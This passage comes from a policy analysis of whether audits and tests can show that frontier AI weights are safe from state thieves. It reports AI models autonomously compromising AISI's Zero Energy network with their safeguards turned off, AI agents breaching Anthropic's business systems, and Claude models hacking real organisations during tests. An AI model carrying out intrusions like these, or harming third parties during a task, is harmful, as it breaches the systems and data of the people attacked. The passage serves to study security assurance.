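A bigger problem is that *p* is the testers' chance of success, not a state's. A $1 million campaign matches OC3's budget but is only a tenth of OC4's and a thousandth of OC5's. Even if we knew that a $1 million campaign had a 1% chance of success, an attacker who could afford a thousand independent campaigns would almost certainly succeed at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%). One who could afford ten would have about a 10% chance.

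A real state wouldn't spend its money like this, and the defenders might learn from the first few attempts. On the other hand, a state could buy things that no $1 million team can, such as several undiscovered software flaws or years of work inside a supplier. A test that costs a few thousand dollars provides even less evidence about OC5.

Failed attacks can still be much better evidence than a clean SOC 2 opinion. In the earlier example with weak, criminal-resistant and state-resistant developers, a clean opinion left a 38% chance that the developer could stop a state. Suppose a very strong team then attacks. It always succeeds against a weak developer, succeeds against a criminal-resistant one 80% of the time, and succeeds against a state-resistant one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the chance that the developer is state-resistant rises from 38% to about 82%.

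An ordinary team might beat the three kinds of developer 90%, 20% and 10% of the time. Its failure would raise the chance that the developer can stop a state only to about 51%, because it would usually fail against a criminal-resistant developer too. Prior beliefs also matter. If we had thought only 2% of developers could stop a state, the strong team's failure would put the chance at about 16%. These numbers are invented, but a customer who hears that an attack failed should first ask how good the attackers were.

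A successful attack is easier to interpret. If a team with $1 million and three months gets the dummy weights out, the developer can't stop an attacker of that strength, and therefore can't stop OC4 or OC5 either, even if earlier attacks failed. The developer should count any help the team was given as part of the attacker's strength. The result stands until the developer fixes the weakness and tests again.

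### Zero Energy

Until recently, a strong test needed an expensive team of people. On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results from attacks that AI models carried out alone. The target was Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network AISI has built. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

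Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, which makes it a better stand-in for an AI developer than most test networks. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Earlier AISI networks had a planted weak route for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model could find a way through without one. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median times and costs.

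| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

The formula for failed attacks also gives a lower bound when every attack succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this network is at least 0.05^(1/12), or about 78%, at 95% confidence.

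Both successful models did original security research, something AISI had not seen models do on its earlier networks. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that AISI's chief executive had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". The fastest run took five hours and cost about $50.

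Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders and responding. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they began as if they already had a foothold.

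The setup error matters less than it might seem, because it resembles a leg-up in a bank test and a state with a year to attack will often get a foothold somewhere. The result is good evidence about the network's inner defences but weak evidence about its outer ones. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

The absence of defenders matters more for weight theft. The models' goal was administrative control of the research systems, and they didn't have to get terabytes of data past anyone. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model scored 52% on evasion, almost no improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Zero Energy was hardened by commercial standards, but it was far less secure than a facility at SL5.

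The models could also do better than they did in these tests. Thesis9 quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". A state could supply all three things that Zorz says could improve them: bigger budgets, better supporting software and a human guide.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about a sixth of the $1,000 budget of an OC1 amateur. Not every amateur could do the same, because OpenAI restricts the most dangerous kinds of help to vetted users, but a state that had stolen the model's weights could remove those restrictions.

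### Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026 the startup Cathedral sent AI agents against Anthropic. Four former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency had founded Cathedral a few months earlier. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got into Anthropic's business systems through other companies' software for sales, human resources and IT.

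Cathedral reported that the agents reached salaries and job offers, meeting transcripts, and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of systems, but said they had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers the same intrusion, which also exposed some customers' contact and account details.

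The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the national security implications, had not disclosed all of its testing, and had broken the rules of Anthropic's programme for outside researchers. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Cathedral said it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to a minimum. No independent party has settled the dispute, and Chowdhary describes Cathedral's report as a draft.

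Cathedral's agents didn't reach the weights, but if they kept their access to a minimum, as Cathedral says, they may not have tried. The intrusion shows that agents could enter some of Anthropic's ordinary business systems in under 12 hours, but it shows very little about the defences around the weights.

Business systems could still help someone steal weights. An intelligence service could use salary records and internal messages to decide which engineers to approach, what to offer them, and how to pose as a colleague. A test limited to the servers that store the weights would miss this route, and a SOC 2 report might too.

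Anthropic's defenders also deserve some credit because, if the company's account is right, they noticed some of the activity on their own. Zero Energy had no defenders who could have done so. We don't know whether Anthropic's defenders would have noticed a more careful intruder.

### Strong tests are getting cheaper

At $168 a run, the 29 failed attacks needed to lower the upper limit to 10% would cost about $4,900 in model usage. The 299 needed for a limit of 1% would cost about $50,000, which is probably less than a single threat-led test of a bank. A developer could repeat the attacks after every major change to its network instead of waiting three years.

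This would be a big improvement, especially for finding weaknesses. If an agent gets in for $168, the developer learns that its defences are inadequate before a thief does. The developer can then fix the weakness and repeat the attack the next day.

A long series of failures is less reassuring, because the limit applies only to the model, instructions and amount of time tested. Even if three hundred runs of GPT-5.6 Sol had all failed against Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have got in. To learn about stronger attackers, a developer would need to vary the models, give them larger budgets and add human experts.

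The test also has to include the defence. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends going beyond passive, vulnerable targets to environments with active defenders. It also reports that one model saved time and money by building on another model's progress. A developer therefore needs to clean up properly after each test, or it may leave a real intruder the kind of back door that CISA's team found.

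Besides paying for model usage, somebody has to build a realistic copy of the developer's network, as AISI did over five months, or run the agents on the live one. Testing on the live network gives better evidence but is riskier. Chowdhary notes that Anthropic disclosed in July that its Claude models had hacked real organisations in three incidents during the company's own tests.

These tests also leave out a state's spies and burglars, because AISI's models worked only through a network. Human testers will still have to try to break into the buildings, and a developer still needs some way to judge how well it vets staff. With AI agents doing more of the network testing, the developer could spend more of its budget on these two tasks.

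### Ratings go out of date

Anyone who tested Zero Energy with GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, the month the model came out, could have truthfully reported that a leading AI model had failed to break in. By mid-November, two newer models could break in almost every time, although nobody had weakened the network.

Bank tests under DORA can be three years apart, and product certificates under the EU's Common Criteria scheme can normally last up to five years. Those intervals make sense if attackers improve slowly, but they are much too long if a network can go from apparently secure to easily compromised in four months.

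AI could also lower the hypothetical device's score. Suppose a capable model cuts the work from two months to two weeks and lets a proficient person do what used to take an expert. Time falls from 7 points to 2 and expertise from 6 to 3, so the total falls from 24 to 16. The device itself hasn't changed, but it now resists attackers only up to Enhanced-Basic, one level lower than before.

How fast this happens depends partly on how soon attackers get capable models without safeguards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are behind the best closed ones. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports a gap of about seven months on an older AISI network. It also reports that a standard-length test there cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If the seven-month gap held, criminals could have something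 like GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-2027. AISI found that the gap had narrowed since 2025, but cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match more recent jumps in ability.

Attacks outside the laboratory are already changing, though less dramatically. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, with lower costs for the attackers. The NCSC added that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses. A week later, on the day AISI published its results, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

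Amateurs and criminals probably have the most to gain from AI agents, because they lack the expertise that agents supply. A leading cyber power already has experts, so a rating against OC4 or OC5 may go out of date more slowly than one against OC1. But states can use agents to attack more targets with the same staff. Chowdhary reports that Anthropic said in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 organisations.

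If agents let a leading power carry out ten times as many OC4 operations, it could target developers it would previously have ignored and retry operations that had failed. Any rating of resistance to a state therefore needs a date, a list of the tools the testers had, and an assumption about how many times the state will try.

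## Could an auditor attest that weights are safe from a state?

An accountant couldn't properly sign a statement that a developer's weights are secure against a state, because there are no criteria for this that two competent examiners would apply in the same way. An accountant could sign narrower statements about which controls a developer runs or how it performed in a test. But these support the larger claim only if someone can show that those controls or that result would be enough to protect the weights from a state.

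### Suitable criteria

Before accepting an examination, an accountant has to check that the criteria are suitable. The AICPA's standards ask for four attributes:

- relevance: the criteria bear on the subject;
- objectivity: they are free from bias;
- measurability: they allow reasonably consistent measurements, in numbers or in words;
- completeness: they omit nothing likely to affect the intended users' decisions.

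Measurable criteria can require some judgment, but "the building is well guarded" would require too much, because one examiner might want two guards and another twenty. A criterion that "two guards stand at every entrance at all hours" would be measurable enough. CPA Exam Coach's *Attestation Engagement Reports A20-238x* lists further preconditions, including that the criteria are available and that the accountant is independent and expects to find evidence.

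Suppose a developer asks an accountant to examine one of these statements.

| | "The weights are secure against OC5" | "The controls of the SL5 Standard are in place and operating" | "The system withstood a specified test by a specified team" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance to theft by a state | Direct | Depends on whether these are the right controls | Depends on how closely the team resembles a state |
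| Objectivity | Depends on whose view of OC5 the examiner adopts | Fairly good, since an outside body wrote the list | Good if an outsider chose the team and the rules |
| Measurability | Poor | Good for most controls, poor where the developer fills in a blank | Good |
| Completeness | Poor, because states keep their best methods secret | Poor as a guide to SL5, because the draft covers only some of the controls | Poor if the developer leaves out other tests |
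| Could an accountant examine it? | No | Yes, if it gives the version and the values in the blanks | Yes, if it covers every test in the period |

The OC5 claim fails mainly on measurability, because RAND's experts disagreed widely about what would stop a state. Two examiners who consulted different experts could reach opposite conclusions about the same data centre.

The claim is also partly a prediction. When accountants examine a financial forecast, they give an opinion on whether its assumptions are reasonable and warn that actual results will usually differ. A company's profits become known within a year or so, but a developer may never find out that its weights were stolen.

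The statement about controls is much easier to examine. An accountant could check that two people approved each operation on the weights and hire an engineer to measure the shielding on the racks. But the SL5 Standard gives no number for the limit on outgoing data, so the statement should include one. Otherwise, "the limit is in place" could be true at 10 kilobits or 10 gigabits per second.

Because a test result is a fact about the past, it suits an agreed-upon procedures engagement, which leaves the conclusion to the reader. However, the developer could report only the tests in which the attack failed. If a team beats the system half the time and the developer pays for five independent tests, there is a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) that at least one attack fails. A truthful report on that test alone would be almost worthless. An accountant could check contracts and invoices for unreported tests,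 but there may be no invoices if the developer runs the attacks itself with AI agents.

### How far the narrower statements go

Assume that a developer can't stop an OC5 operation without the SL5 controls. Then

P(secure) = P(controls in place) × P(secure, given the controls).

Suppose an examination makes us 95% sure that the controls are in place, and we think a system with them has a 30% chance of being secure against OC5. The chance that the controls are in place and the system is secure is then 28.5%. A perfect examination would raise this only to 30%, because nearly all the doubt is about whether the controls are sufficient, which the accountant has not examined.

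A test does bear on that doubt. Suppose the controls are certainly in place, and a strong team fails 90% of the time against a system that is secure against OC5 and 50% of the time against one that is not. If the team fails, the probability of security rises from 30% to about 44%. If it succeeds, the probability falls to about 8%. With these invented numbers, a developer could have two true, favourable statements and still be more likely than not to lose its weights to a top-priority operation.

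### Frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much deeper examination. Outside experts would get secure access to a developer's confidential information, check its safety and security claims, and compare its practices with relevant standards. Theft of weights falls under information security, one of the paper's four categories of risk.

They want auditors to look at the whole company. That would avoid the problem with SOC 2's system boundary, which is that an audit of the public service alone could be accurate but misleading.

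The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model; some internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internal workings; samples of logs; decision records; past incidents; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
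| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their weights; any system, process or decision; continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections; hardware samples that auditors may destroy; several independent teams | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

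Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the top two levels were not yet feasible but might become feasible in 2027 with enough investment.

An AAL describes how sure the auditors are of their conclusion, including whether the company could have fooled them, while RAND's security levels (SLs) describe how strong a thief the company can stop. An AAL-4 audit could therefore establish with very high confidence that a criminal gang could steal the weights. A customer needs both ratings, such as "SL3, at AAL-2".

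The higher levels address a weakness of SOC 2, its heavy reliance on management's description. In an interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A developer could similarly tighten its limit on outgoing data only for the week of an inspection. Continuous monitoring and surprise visits make this harder. But Brundage and colleagues concede that some small actions with large consequences are difficult to detect, such as carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

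SOC 2 and ISO 27001 have been described as mature and widely adopted, and the assessment of protections for model weights as far less developed. A developer may therefore have a good conventional security record even though outsiders have done little to examine how it protects its weights.

The proposal doesn't fill that gap by itself. It acknowledges that frontier AI has no accepted auditing criteria that are detailed enough, so auditors at any level would still need someone to specify the attacker and the standard. It also offers little yet on how to audit developers in China. Several of its authors work for organisations that might carry out the audits, such as METR and Apollo Research. That doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to want other estimates of the costs and benefits.

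### Experts, secrets and fees

Accounting firms employ few people who know how an intelligence service would attack a data centre. They usually hire specialists to fill such gaps, and O'Reilly's *AT-C 105 Concepts Common to All Attestation Engagements* has sections on specialists and on using another practitioner's work. Brundage and colleagues suggest a lead auditor who coordinates subcontractors and takes responsibility for the result. But the person who signs the report may be unable to judge the specialists' work. A lead auditor could lead in name only while a subcontractor runs the audit, and each firm could assume that another has checked the difficult part. Good specialists are also scarce. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the main organisations assessing frontier AI safety have only a few hundred full-time staff on this work, although there are many more conventional penetration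 testers.

Classified knowledge is a harder problem, since the people who know most about what states can do mostly can't discuss it. Auditors could get security clearances, or a government could define the attacker they should assume, as the NRC does for nuclear plants. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) goes further and proposes making the labs' security a national security responsibility. But under the attestation standards, only people who can see the criteria may use the report. A published audit opinion based on secret criteria would break that rule, and readers couldn't tell how demanding the criteria were. The US government's framework for AI models already has this problem. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration hadn't released the framework, which left outsiders unsure even which models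 it covered. An agency that knows of a software flaw may also prefer to exploit it rather than tell an auditor.

Developers still choose and pay their auditors, although the AICPA's ethics committee has clarified its independence rules for examinations, effective 15 June 2026, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an attest engagement*. In other fields, rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist firm would find it difficult to stay below those thresholds. With six equal clients, for example, it would get about 17% of its fees from each.

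Brundage and colleagues suggest that the money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. They like insurers because an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, but they don't recommend any one option because there is little evidence on how well they work. The argument for insurers is weaker for theft by states, because Lloyd's of London has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks since 2023. An insurer that won't pay for a loss has little reason to find out how likely it is. A levy seems better, though whoever administers it could come under pressure from the industry or the government.

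Self-certification would be worse than any of these. The same proposal cites Boeing, which had come to certify 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself before two crashes killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were meant to represent the regulator reported undue pressure from management. The draft SL5 Standard lets the company's own security chief approve a site, which would put that person in a similar position.

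A useful report also contains details that would help a thief. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full version to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and publishing a summary that the auditor attests is fair. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers receive the company's risk reports with only legally necessary redactions. They publish their view of the reasoning and of whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in the company.

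This is a good arrangement for a reader who trusts the reviewers, but it has three gaps where theft by a state is concerned:

- The policy requires the review only for a heavily redacted report on a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, or when the trust that helps to govern the company asks for one.
- Reviewers must have experience of testing models for dangerous capabilities. The policy doesn't require any experience of counterintelligence or physical security.
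- The reviewers' own computers become a target, because they may hold a list of the developer's weak points.

Anthropic also commissions an outside check of its compliance about once a year, but the check covers procedure, not results. How much to publish is also in dispute across the industry. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites a Reuters story from October about a fight over what independent reviews would make public.

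An auditor who overcomes these obstacles may still refuse the work. A firm that wrongly vouched for a developer's security could face claims far larger than its fee, so it has good reason to avoid the riskiest clients, whose security matters most. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who follow best practice, but warn that careless drafting could leave neither the auditor nor the developer liable.

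### An argument for reviewers to attack

In an assurance case, a developer states a claim about its system and sets out the argument and evidence for it. Reviewers then look for flaws in the argument. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power use a version called a safety case.

Suppose developer B claims that an OC4 operation couldn't copy its weights within a year. The argument might have six premises:

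1. B has a complete inventory of every copy of the weights.
2. Each copy is in an enclave with a single outgoing connection.
3. Hardware limits that connection to 25 kilobits per second.
4. A thief needs at least a tenth of the 2-terabyte file.
5. Nobody can raise the limit or remove a disk without approval from two custodians.
6. The state has not recruited two custodians.

A tenth of the file is 1.6 trillion bits, which would take about two years to send at that speed. An OC4 operation has one year, so the claim follows if all six premises are true and B hasn't overlooked another way to get the data out.

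Reviewers can challenge each step. They might find an old backup that isn't in the inventory, or a maintenance port that nobody counted as a connection. If a twentieth of the file were enough for a thief, the theft would take about a year and B's safety margin would disappear.

Checking the six premises would take different kinds of expertise. An accountant could examine the inventory, the connections, the limit and the approvals. Machine learning engineers would have to judge how much of the file a thief needs. Probably only an intelligence agency could say much about recruitment, and even it might be wrong. If each premise were 95% likely and independent of the others, the probability that all six are true would be about 74%.

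This is a big improvement on a SOC 2 examination, in which nobody has to explain why the controls would stop a particular thief. It also resembles an accountant's examination of a forecast, because in both, reviewers judge whether the assumptions support the prediction. Anthropic recommends something close to this for the industry. It asks developers for "a strong argument" about the danger from stolen weights and would ideally have third parties judge whether the argument is adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on the company's own risk reports.

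The main danger is that a developer starts from the conclusion and collects evidence for it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Reviewers therefore need time, access and some reward for finding mistakes. An assurance case that nobody has seriously challenged may provide no more assurance than a long system description.

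### A specimen statement

Here is what independent examiners might publish about developer B. All the details are invented.

> We examined how developer B protected the weights of its model M4 from 1 September to 30 November 2026, including all 14 copies at two data centres and a backup site. B aims to stop OC4 operations, which have about 100 people, a year and $10 million. Our evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that an attacker with $2 million and three months, working through the network, would probably fail to copy the weights. For 12 weeks, a team with that budget tried to remove a dummy file of the same size, starting from an engineer's account. It also ran GPT-6.2 Astra 400 times with safeguards off. Every attempt failed, and B's staff noticed the team on day 23. In B's only other test this year, in March, the testers removed the file; B has since closed that route. We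 did not examine the recruitment or coercion of staff, break-ins at the buildings, or tampering with chips before delivery, and we reach no conclusion about OC5. A public fund paid for this work. This statement expires on 28 February 2027, or earlier if B moves the weights, B raises its limit on outgoing data, or anyone releases a model better at hacking.

The central sentence of a Type II SOC 2 opinion on the same company would usually read roughly like this:

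> In our opinion, in all material respects, the controls in management's description operated effectively from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2026, and so gave reasonable assurance that developer B met its service commitments and system requirements, based on the trust services criteria for security.

| | Specimen statement | SOC 2 opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | $2 million and three months, through the network | None |
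| Assets | 14 copies of one model's weights | The system in management's description |
| Exclusions | Recruitment, break-ins, tampered chips, OC5 | General limits such as human error, plus any firms that management has carved out |
| Tests | Attacks, including one that succeeded | Tests of individual controls, which the restricted report lists |
| Expiry | A date, with events that would bring it forward | None, though the opinion covers a fixed period |

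"Probably" is the least well supported word in the specimen. If the 400 failed runs were independent, they put the model's chance of success per run below about 0.7% at 95% confidence. But one failed campaign by human testers is much weaker evidence, so the examiners must also be relying on B's controls and on its argument for them. A reader can see this and disagree with their conclusion. An accountant could verify the number of copies, the dates and the list of tests, and leave the conclusion to security specialists.

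A state can learn from the exclusions where nobody has tested B's defences. This probably helps it only a little, because a capable intelligence service would consider bribery and tampering anyway. The statement doesn't reveal which route the testers used in March or how high the limit on outgoing data is.

B would also have a commercial reason not to publish. It would be disclosing a successful attack and a long list of exclusions, while a competitor could simply put "SOC 2 Type II" on its website. Some buyers would choose the competitor. A regulator, or a customer as large as the Department of Defense, could remove this disadvantage by requiring every frontier developer to publish a statement in the same form.
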